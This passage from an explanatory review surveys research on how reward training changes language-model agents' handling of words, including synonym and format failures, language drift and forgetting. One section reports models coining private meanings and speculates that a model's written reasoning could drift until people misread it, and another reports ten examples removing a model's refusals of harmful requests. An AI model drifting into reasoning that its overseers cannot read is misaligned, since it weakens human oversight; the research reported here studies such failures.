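| Synonyms for the commands | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The results with new nouns might look like evidence that the agent kept its general understanding of words. The result with invented words suggests otherwise, because "faze dax" has no meaning to understand. To find a faze dax, the agent only has to match the words in the instruction to the same words in the description. It can do this equally well with "red key", and a robot that worked this way would fetch a poisonous apple as readily as any other object that matched its instruction. (The paper's main text mentions a 13% drop with invented words, which disagrees with its detailed results. In a separate experiment on the "go to" task alone, success fell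 from 0.82 to 0.74.)

Replacing the command words with synonyms caused a much larger failure. The team used only synonyms that Flan-T5 had accepted as synonyms when asked, so the starting model knew to some extent that the words were equivalent. But RL adjusted the relative probabilities of "turn", "go" and "pick", and training didn't require "rotate", "move" and "take" to follow the same pattern. Carta and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting to the command words. The result comes from only two training runs and has a wide margin of error (±0.12).

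The starting model did even worse with the synonyms, so the trained model's failure with them is not a loss of an earlier ability. When only the commands were translated into French, success on the "go to" task did fall, from 26% before training to 15% after, even though RL had raised success with English commands from 27% to about 80%. Random choice would have succeeded 30% of the time, so the starting model had shown little useful understanding of the French commands. With the whole game in French, both models almost always failed.

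The agent learned little about some words even though they mattered for the reward. In "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball", the agent has to pick up the ball first. RL raised the success rate from 13% to 17% on instructions with "after", and from 12% to 22% on instructions with "then", which give the actions in order. The margins of error overlap, but on one test prompt with "after", the model favoured the wrong direction after training.

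Carta and colleagues also showed that reward can override the ordinary use of a word. They trained an agent in a version of the game where "turn left" turned it right and "turn right" turned it left. The agent did worse at first, then learned about as quickly as in the normal game. The descriptions still used "left" in the usual way, so the agent had to use the command "turn right" to turn towards a box on its left. This was correct in that game, and the experiment did not test how the agent would interpret "left" elsewhere.

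### Overfitting to the format of the prompt

An agent can fail even when every important word stays the same. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) studied prompt overfitting, where an agent succeeds with the wording used in training but fails with other wordings that carry the same information. They used BabyAI-Text and the medium household games, and wrote each situation in four formats. The first listed the possible actions, the goal, the description and the objects the agent was carrying on separate lines. The second reordered these parts, the third marked them with tags, and the fourth turned them into ordinary prose.

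The team trained models with PPO for 500,000 steps, with five runs per set-up. On the household games, the 78-million- and 780-million-parameter versions of Flan-T5 succeeded over 90% of the time in their training format, up from at most 45% before RL. Success fell by over 30% when the household games switched from the first format to prose, and by a similar amount when BabyAI-Text switched to tags. In one household game, the 780-million-parameter model alternated between two actions four times before continuing.

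Larger models had the same problem on the household games, as these success rates after training on the first format show:

| Model | Format used in training | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

These drops are measured relative to the trained model's success on its best format. Training on one format still raised average success across all four above the starting model's level. For the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, the average on the household games rose from 0.38 to 0.83. Prompt overfitting in these experiments is therefore mostly a failure to apply a new skill to other wordings, and doesn't show that the models lost an ability they had before.

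To find out why format mattered so much, Aissi and colleagues compared the models' internal states using cosine similarity. In the 780-million-parameter model, after RL on one format, different situations in the same format had an average similarity of 0.997, while the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.458. The model's internal states reflected the format far more than the situation. The starting model had almost the same figures, 0.998 and 0.469, so RL had not caused this. RL taught the model to act well from the internal states for one format and left those for other formats largely unchanged.

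The team also measured saliency, an estimate of how much each part of the prompt contributes to the probability of the chosen action. Before RL, the smallest Flan-T5 relied most on the list of carried objects in the reordered format, and on the possible actions in the first and third formats. After RL on the first format, it relied more on the goal in that format, but the parts it relied on still varied across the other formats. Training on all four formats made success more even across them but did not remove this variation.

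Aissi and colleagues also tested the models more directly for lost knowledge by asking them questions about the household world. In one question, the models had to choose which item could be useful for washing clothes: a highlighter, crackers, laundry detergent or a cupcake. Accuracy on such questions was 48.7% before RL and 49.0% after RL on one format. On questions about how many objects were in a given place, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 13.4%. RL added little knowledge about household objects, but on average it didn't erase any. The questions did not test words that conflict with a trained habit, as "poisonous" does.

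### Making different wordings look alike

Aissi and colleagues reduced prompt overfitting by adding a second objective, a contrastive loss, to PPO. Let z_i(s) be the model's internal state for situation s written in format i. For two formats i and j and another situation s′, the loss is the average of

max(0, ‖z_i(s) − z_j(s)‖² − ‖z_i(s) − z_i(s′)‖² + 1).

The first distance is between two wordings of the same situation, and the second is between two situations in the same wording. The loss is zero when the first squared distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. For example, squared distances of 4 and 2 give a loss of 3, while 0.5 and 2 give a loss of 0. In the starting models, the first distance was large and the second was small, so the loss penalized the existing arrangement.

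The full training objective was

PPO loss + α · (average contrastive loss over all pairs of formats),

with α set to 0.5. The model played the games in only one format, but the contrastive loss used all four. The table shows average success across the four formats.

| Flan-T5 model and game | Before RL | RL on one format | RL on four formats | RL on one format with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
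| 78 million parameters, household | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 780 million parameters, household | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 78 million parameters, BabyAI-Text | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 780 million parameters, BabyAI-Text | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The contrastive loss also helped with a fifth format the models had not seen in training. On the household games, the 78-million-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time in this format, compared with 77% after RL on four formats. For the 780-million-parameter model, the figures were 86% and 80%. Accuracy rose to 63% on the household questions and 52% on the counting questions. In the 780-million-parameter model, the similarity between two wordings of the same situation rose from 0.458 to 0.812.

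The method was less reliable on BabyAI-Text. The smallest model still did much better in some formats than in others, and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo did worse when the prompt was in prose. Results also depended on which internal state the team applied the loss to. In one comparison, the success rate in the prose format was 93% with the state of the first token and 66% with the average over all tokens.

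In the apple case, this training loss would help the robot treat "poisonous apple" and "toxic apple" alike. It could also keep the robot's internal states for good and poisonous apples apart, since these are different situations. Both effects require poisonous apples in the examples used for the loss, and the robot wouldn't learn from this loss which apples to leave.

### Agents that changed what words meant

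Earlier work on language drift provides clearer cases of words acquiring new meanings. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes language drift as damage to grammar and meaning that arises when researchers combine supervised language learning with RL. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied it with two small translation models, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. Both models continued to learn, and the first earned more reward when the second assigned a higher probability to the correct German sentence.

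The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one run, the first model began to write "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second model had learned the new usage and correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child".

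Most of the improvement in German did not require drift, since the German score still reached 22.37 when Lee and colleagues kept the first model fixed and trained only the second. Rewarding the first model for fluent English raised the English score to 21.63. Adding a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene raised it to 23.65, and the German score to 27.87. Fluency alone cannot preserve meaning, because a fluent sentence can still describe the wrong thing.

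Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained one model to describe a picture so that another could pick it out of a pair. When the describing model was tuned on reward without a KL penalty, its partner chose correctly on 82% of difficult pairs, but human listeners on only 62%. A KL penalty raised human accuracy to 69%, still below the 78% for a captioning model with no reward training. Humans did best, at 86%, when the researchers froze the captioning model and used reward only to choose among its sentences.

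Freezing did not prevent every error of meaning, though. One system of this kind used "tree" for the ground, because the reward could still favour a wrong sentence from those the frozen model produced. The models could also give a true sentence a private meaning. In one case, the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but its partner still chose the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two models had come to share a more specific meaning, such as a yellow hat.

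Word meanings could drift in a similar way in a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, if RL rewards only the final answer. The same model writes and reads the reasoning, so its writing and reading can both adapt to an unusual use of a word, as the two translation models did with "punk". The answer could then be right even though a person would misunderstand the reasoning. A KL penalty on the reasoning would discourage unusual uses, but in the picture game such a penalty reduced drift without removing it.

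## Is the meaning erased, or does the model stop acting on it?

Agents trained by reward on household tasks seem to keep the meanings of words but often fail to act on them. The most direct evidence comes from *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. An agent in ALFWorld reads an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable", then moves around, opens drawers and picks things up. Gruppi and colleagues had inferred a loss of meaning from game scores and a plot of word vectors. Because the ALFWorld agents could answer questions, Kim and colleagues could ask them what a word referred to and also watch how they acted on it.

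### Household agents and synonyms

Every ALFWorld instruction follows one of twelve templates and names objects by their labels in the simulation. For the ALFWorld-Para benchmark, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite 226 of these instructions in 29 ways each, producing 6,554 new instructions. Some rewrites changed only how the request was phrased, as in "the sidetable is currently missing a book". Others changed only the names of the objects, either by adding a word ("hardcover book") or by using a synonym ("novel"), and the rest changed both. The team checked a sample of 328 rewrites and judged that 319 kept the original task. The doubtful ones included "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg.

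The eight agents were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each was trained with RL on ALFWorld using PPO, GRPO or one of two newer algorithms for long tasks, GiGPO and StraTA. The best agent, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, completed 95.8% of the original tasks and 61.8% of the rewritten ones. Across all eight agents, the success rate was 32% to 52% lower on the rewritten tasks, in relative terms.

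Synonyms caused most of the fall. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all phrasings of the request. The last two models were prompted and had no RL training on ALFWorld.

| Model | Original object names | Added word | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting model | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| After PPO | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| After GRPO | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| After GiGPO | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
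| After StraTA | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral Small 3, 24 billion parameters | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |

Training on a few fixed sentences hardly changed the agents' knowledge of synonyms. Kim and colleagues gave each model the 111 substitute names from the benchmark, one at a time, along with all 82 object labels in ALFWorld, and asked in five different wordings which label the name referred to. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly almost 80% of the time and the smaller ones about 50%, both before and after training, compared with 1.2% for guessing. The names that the larger models always got wrong were mostly odd ones, such as "range eye" for a stove burner, and the starting model missed largely the same ones.

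The team then counted the steps at which an agent could see the target but had not yet taken it, and calculated the share at which it took the target. An agent that sees the book, wanders off, returns and then takes it scores one out of two. Under the original names, the trained agents took the target at over 90% of these steps, but under synonyms they did so at only 20% to 56%. Because this is a share of steps, not tasks, an agent that lingers beside an object without taking it lowers the figure a great deal. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at binding, which means connecting a word in the instruction to an object they have met and acting on that connection.

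A second simulation, ScienceWorld, gave similar results. Its tasks include finding out whether an object conducts electricity. With synonyms, the average score of four trained agents fell from 50.9 to 29.9, while rephrasing the request made almost no difference. The agents matched 70% to 74% of the synonyms to the right objects, compared with 71% for the starting model.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the failure?

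These results are good evidence against erasure, but they don't show that RL made the agents worse at handling synonyms. The starting model completed only 4.4% of tasks with synonyms, and every version trained from it did better. General-purpose models without RL on ALFWorld also lost 21% to 46% of their success on the rewritten instructions. The trained agents mostly failed to extend a new skill to new words, as in the prompt overfitting that Aissi and colleagues found.

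The log-odds from the apple calculation show how far the skill extended. PPO raised the log-odds of success by 2.26 with the original names and by 0.95 with synonyms, so about 42% of the rise carried over. The share was 40% for StraTA and 83% for GRPO. GiGPO is hard to compare cleanly because its agent ran in different software from the starting model. With an added word, between 94% and 103% of the rise carried over. These figures are rough because success on a whole task is not a single choice.

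The result for added words is the most relevant to the apple case, because "poisonous apple" also adds a word to a familiar name. The benchmark rewards an agent for matching "book" in "hardcover book" and ignoring "hardcover", but the same habit would be harmful with "poisonous". However, "hardcover" gives the agent no reason to act differently, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent would also ignore a word that should change its behavior. The experiment also put the added words in the instruction, whereas the warning in the apple case is on the object.

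Some results suggest a real decline. In ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter starting model took a visible target at 41.3% of steps when objects were renamed with synonyms, and some agents trained from it fell below that rate. In ScienceWorld, the starting model's rate was 16.4%, and the rates after RL ranged from 4.2% to 65.9%. RL made some agents less likely to take an object under an unfamiliar name and others much more likely. Kim and colleagues do not identify what causes this difference.

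An agent that passes a book while looking for a "novel" may also be acting sensibly, because it has seen only part of the house and the next drawer could contain something labelled "novel". During training, an object with exactly the right label always existed, so the agent did better by continuing to look. One of the team's comparison methods immediately replaced each name in the instruction with the closest match among the objects seen so far. For the GiGPO agent, this raised success with synonyms from 12.1% to 41.9% but lowered success with the original names from 89.2% to 62.5%, because the method often settled on a wrong object before the right one had come into view.

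Reasonable waiting would not explain a failure by the robot with the poisonous apple, since the warning is already in front of it. To find out how much of the synonym failure comes from such waiting, an experimenter could let the agent open every drawer before giving it the instruction. If the agent still left the book alone, it could not be because it was waiting to see what was in the drawers.

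### Rewriting the instruction

If the skill is intact and only the connection is missing, supplying the connection should restore success. Kim and colleagues supplied the connection with a program called BINDIntent, which changes the instruction but not the agent's weights. It measures how close the name in the instruction is to each label seen so far, using word vectors built partly from a database of relations between words. It accepts only an exact match at first, then slightly more distant matches with each step.

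It also estimates the chance that nothing better will turn up:

P = pᵏ,

where p is the probability that one unseen object would be a worse match than the current best, and k is the number of places still unexplored. If p is 0.95, then P is 0.36 with 20 places left and 0.86 with three. The program commits to a match at random, in such a way that the chance of having committed by any step equals the highest P so far. It then puts the familiar label into the instruction, so that "novel" becomes "book".

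With BINDIntent, the GiGPO agent's success with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, while its success with the original names hardly changed. Once the instruction contained the familiar word, the agent could often complete the task. But BINDIntent gets its synonyms from outside the agent, so the improvement doesn't show that the agent itself could link "novel" to "book".

Another of the team's comparison methods tests this more directly. At every step, the program prompted the agent's own language model to identify which of the objects seen so far the instruction referred to, or to answer "None", and wrote the answer into the instruction. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter agents' success rates (%) with synonyms.

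| RL algorithm | No help | Agent's own answers | BINDIntent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6 | 21.1 | 46.3 |
| GRPO | 19.7 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| GiGPO | 12.1 | 23.9 | 57.6 |
| StraTA | 15.0 | 41.9 | 44.3 |

The agents' own answers helped all four of them, as expected if they had knowledge they were not using. For three of the four, though, the gain was less than half the gain from BINDIntent. A score of almost 80% on a complete list therefore overstates what the agents can work out during a task. The list always contained the right answer, but during a task the agent also has to recognise when it has not seen the right object.

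### When models know but do not act

RL can narrow such a gap, as it did in the gambling game that Schmied and colleagues used, but the improvement was not steady. After 10,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried fewer of the buttons than before training, and it came to try about 12% more only later. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%, because it rewarded exploration directly.

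In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to find where its knowledge fails to affect its actions. They placed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step. Over 200 runs, it made 3,194 decisions, writing out its reasoning before each one.

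The team trained probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal state. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is then

R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken),

where both averages run over the situations that the probes consider likely. A model that acts on what it represents has a gap near zero.

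The gap between belief and action fell from 0.467 before the written reasoning to 0.268 after it. On situations absent from their training, the probes found the exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning but only 13.1% after it, so the smaller gap did not come from a more precise internal record of the grid. The 0.467 figure is shaky, however, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before the reasoning, and guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%.

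The model also sometimes chose a worse move while answering direct questions about its situation correctly. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning, asked the model about its surroundings, and checked which move it currently preferred. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of six answers about the current situation going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in its path and still walked into it.

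To see what controlled the model's choice, the team then added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual action, and switched 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Changing the internal state was much less effective. At a site where a probe could predict how decided the model was, pushing the state towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole state over up to 12 tokens with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

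For the robot, a better test than a probe would be to add a sentence about the poison to its reasoning and see whether it then leaves the apple alone. This hint would be less direct than the one in the grid experiment, where the added sentence named the move itself. Okcu and colleagues did not compare the model before and after RL, so their results show what such a gap can look like but not whether RL creates it.

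### Reasoning that stops depending on the prompt

RL can also weaken a word's influence by changing the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on several small games. In one, the model chose between two options called Teacher and Engineer, with Engineer being riskier but having the higher reward. Early in training, the model discussed what the two names suggested, but later it repeated fixed phrases. The team called this the Echo Trap: RL reinforces a few patterns of reasoning that happened to earn reward until the model produces little else. The average length of the reasoning fell from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 training steps, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it fell from 307 to 90.

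Even so, the trained model still used the job names. When the options became Librarian and Trader, which were not in its training, it succeeded every time, and a version trained to answer without reasoning succeeded 81% of the time. When the team reversed the usual associations, so that the names pointed to the wrong choice, success fell to 68% with reasoning and 56% without, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had learned to rely on the names' ordinary associations because they helped it earn the reward, unlike the meaning of "poisonous" in the apple case.

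Short or repetitive reasoning is at least easy to notice. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a less visible failure, which they called template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it no longer depends on the prompt. Developers often monitor training with entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, and entropy can miss this failure. For prompts X and reasoning texts Z,

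H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X),

where H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning and H(Z | X) is its variety for a single prompt. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. In template collapse, I(X; Z) approaches zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

The test for this needs no second model. For each piece of reasoning, the program calculates the probability the trained model assigns to it after every prompt in the batch, then checks whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. In the team's experiments, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this measure began to fall well before task success did. Across training runs, the best version of the measure had a modest correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between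 −0.11 and −0.14.

The proposed cause is the weak learning signal that Razin and colleagues had analysed. On prompts that give little signal, the KL penalty and the bonus for varied outputs still act on the model. The team measured both forces and found that the strength of each was the same whether or not a prompt's rewards varied. But a KL penalty pulls the model towards what the starting model would write for that particular prompt, so equal strength does not prove that the pull is unrelated to the prompt.

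An experiment that changed the training gives better evidence for the proposed cause. The team updated the model only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. With PPO, the best success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a navigation game, but barely changed on two maths tasks. With GRPO, the navigation score fell by three points.

For the robot, one could collect its reasoning about good and poisonous apples and check whether the model's probabilities match each text to the right apple. If the probabilities did no better than chance, the label could not be affecting the action through the written reasoning. It could still affect the action directly, because the model's input contains both the label and the reasoning when it acts.

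### Telling erasure from disuse

No single test settles whether a meaning is gone, because each can suggest kept knowledge for the wrong reason.

| Test | Result that suggests the robot kept the meaning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a direct question | It answers that the apple is unsafe | It may say this about every apple |
| Probe the internal state | A classifier can tell poisonous apples from good ones | The classifier may pick up the word and not the danger |
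| Change the prompt | It leaves the apple under a different wording | The new wording may supply the missing knowledge |
| Retrain briefly | It leaves the apple after a few examples | The examples may have taught the rule afresh |

Changing the prompt can restore abilities that appear to have been lost in training, according to earlier work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that Palit and colleagues cite. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case that the researchers produced on purpose. They first used SFT to teach a model several ways of behaving, each tied to a cue in the prompt, and then applied RL to questions marked with one formatting tag. Performance on the same questions with another tag fell to zero, although the model could still answer them with the tag used in RL. Training had changed which behaviour the model expressed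 after each tag. Because the researchers built the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that a model can score zero and still have the ability, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

Brief retraining is more convincing evidence that knowledge survived when the test uses material left out of the retraining. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* tested a model this way. The old task was to answer questions about invented people, and the team retrained the model on half of them and tested it on the other half. It answered 96% of those questions correctly, even at the end of training on the new task. The loss was therefore mostly in how the model applied its knowledge to the questions, and the team called this spurious forgetting.

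The same paper applied a quicker version of the test to safety training. Ten examples that taught Llama 2 to adopt an obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This fast recovery suggests that much of the earlier training had survived, although ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse everything. An experimenter could test the robot in a similar way by retraining it on apples labelled "poisonous" and testing it on apples labelled "soaked in bleach", with good apples mixed in to check whether it now refuses them all.

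Palit and colleagues found a mechanism by which training can hide facts without erasing them. They tracked how the scores of a model's possible answers changed as it learned new facts, and split the change into two parts:

change in scores = part common to all old facts + part specific to each fact.

The common part made the new answers more likely regardless of the question. It resembles the rise in the general tendency to take apples, which can outweigh a warning that still works. In a small model trained from scratch, the common part caused a sudden collapse in the recall of old facts, and subtracting it left recall almost perfect. The specific part, which resembles a change in the meaning of a single word, grew slowly and caused a gradual, lasting loss.

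The common part sometimes faded on its own. When the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts fell and then partly returned, although none of the old facts appeared in the training. When it learned who made real products, recall never recovered. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common part kept helping the model answer. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, which means that training had hidden them rather than erased them.

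These experiments used supervised training, and nobody has run them on an agent trained by RL to fetch things. But if RL behaves similarly, the apple case is closer to the real products than to the invented people, because every training example calls for the same response. A general tendency to take apples would keep earning reward, so further training on good apples would not correct it.

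## Does training in one environment make an agent worse in others?

Training by reward in one environment usually leaves an agent about as good in others, or slightly better, though a few combinations of environments cause large losses. A lower score in a new environment is not enough to show that the agent has lost understanding. Suppose engineers train a household robot to fetch apples and then test it on washing dishes, which it did correctly 30% of the time before training. A score of 30% after training would mean no gain at washing dishes, and 10% would mean a loss. But the robot could score lower because it gives commands in the wrong format or stops too early. To show a loss of understanding, the engineers would also have to find that it no longer acts on words it used to act on.

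### One training environment, five tests

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. These were the ALFWorld household; the BabyAI grid; WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a request; SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine; and TextCraft, where it makes items by Minecraft's rules. They trained a separate agent in each environment, then tested every agent in all five, averaging eight attempts at each task. The table shows how much each 7-billion-parameter agent's score, out of 100, changed from the starting model's.

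| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

These agents gained an average of 41 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller agents gained 51 points and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both sizes, 28 of the 40 scores in environments the agents hadn't trained in rose and 12 fell, nine of those 12 by less than 2.5 points. Some of the gains are easy to explain. In WebShop, for example, the starting model tended to paste the whole request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA had learned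 to search for the key details.

The largest loss came from BabyAI training, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The reverse happened in ALFWorld, where the smaller model's score fell from 13.2 to 4.5 and the larger model's rose slightly. The harm therefore can't depend only on the training and test environments. Some of it may also be chance, because averaging eight attempts reduces random variation in play but not in training.

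Shopping requires understanding words for things such as colours and sizes, so the WebShop loss could in principle be a loss of understanding. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the agents' failures into eight types. Contradictions and forgotten results made up 4.3% of WebShop failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. This suggests trouble keeping track of a long task, but they compared trained agents with each other, so the analysis doesn't show what BabyAI training changed. A direct test would use pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as a snack "with nuts" and a snack "without nuts". An agent that had stopped acting on "without" would buy the same snack each time, whereas one that had only become a worse shopper would fail at both kinds of request.

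### Training in two environments in sequence

The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving, then trained it in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average, and in five pairs it rose. The largest fall was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. WebShop scores show how much the effect of BabyAI training depended on what came before it:

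| Training | WebShop score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 |
| TextCraft, then BabyAI | 23.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 |
| WebShop, then BabyAI | 86.4 |
| BabyAI, then WebShop | 83.6 |

BabyAI training did almost no harm to the shopping skill that an agent had learned through reward in WebShop. It harmed only the weaker performance of agents that had never trained there. If BabyAI training had erased the meanings of words needed for shopping, the WebShop-trained agent should have got worse too, unless it had learned to earn reward without using those meanings. The fall to 10.3 is therefore unlikely to be the result of erased word meanings.

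However, this retention gives little reason to expect that the robot in the apple case will keep leaving poisonous apples alone. That habit comes from pretraining, and no reward has ever reinforced it, so it is more like the untrained shopping ability that BabyAI training damaged.

Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. Training in ALFWorld and then in WebShop lowered it to 49.7, a loss that testing the effect of each environment separately would not have revealed.

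When Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five environments one after another, it ended up about as good as a model trained on a mixture of them, although its ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded more than the others along the way. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in models trained by RL on a series of image-based reasoning tasks.

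### Did a list of valid actions cause the harm?

BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent comes to depend on this list, gets worse at reasoning through long tasks, and then fails to choose valid actions in environments without a list. If so, the agent could fail at a WebShop task even though it still fully understands the request.

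The paper's own scores fit the hypothesis poorly. Like WebShop, TextCraft and ALFWorld don't give a list at every step, yet the 7-billion-parameter agent improved slightly in both after BabyAI training. The smaller agent improved even in WebShop.

Two Stanford students tested the hypothesis directly in a 2026 course report. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in BabyAI for 300 steps of GRPO, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. They did one training run of each kind and tested on 50 BabyAI games and 80 ALFWorld games.

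| Agent | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
| Trained with fixed examples | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

The agent trained with the list lost 0.048 when the list was removed, about the same as the agent trained without it and less than the starting model. If training with the list had made the agent dependent on it, that agent should have lost the most. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help either agent.

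The students concluded that the hypothesis does not hold, but their experiment could not have reproduced the loss that prompted it. The starting model solved only about one ALFWorld game in 80, so its score could hardly fall. They did not test WebShop, and they used the smaller model, whose WebShop score had risen in the original study. Their BabyAI training also added only about 5 points, compared with 25 in the original study. Their result instead suggests that an agent can train with such a list without coming to rely on it.

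In one of their ALFWorld examples, the task was to heat an apple and put it in the bin. The trained agent went to the fridge, found bread, lettuce and a potato, and took the potato. It then got stuck, at one point trying to cool the potato with "refrigerator 1" when the game called it "fridge 1". The students blame a habit from BabyAI, where going straight to the nearest plausible object usually works. The agent seems to have ignored the word "apple", but this example is not evidence that training caused the mistake, because the starting model also failed nearly every game.

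### Which environments do the least harm elsewhere?

Losses also occur when every environment lists the valid actions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) included such a list in the prompts for all four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the ScienceWorld laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO in one environment at a time, for 150 steps, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

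The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so training in another environment could hardly make it worse there. The team therefore prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The second had a supervised warm-up on expert ScienceWorld examples, mixed with ALFWorld and WebShop attempts generated by the first.

All 12 scores in untrained environments fell when training started from the model with the warm-up, and four of six fell when it started from the other model. Most such scores rose in the study by Xi and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and prepared them differently, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

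Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that go with smaller losses in other environments, and settled on two. State information richness is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long series of actions, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The table lists both measures alongside the results for the model with the warm-up. Its last column averages the losses in the other three environments.

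| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain there (points) | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

Training in an environment with similar realism and wording can hurt an agent's performance more than training in a very different one. Training in ALFWorld lowered success in ScienceWorld from 18% to 10%, although both involve moving between rooms and handling everyday objects. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle described by coordinates, lowered it only to 13%.

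How much each agent learned doesn't fully explain its losses in other environments. The ALFWorld agent gained most and lost most, but when the team trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, its gain rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's, while its average loss elsewhere rose only to 4.7. Longer training did make the Sokoban agent's loss worse.

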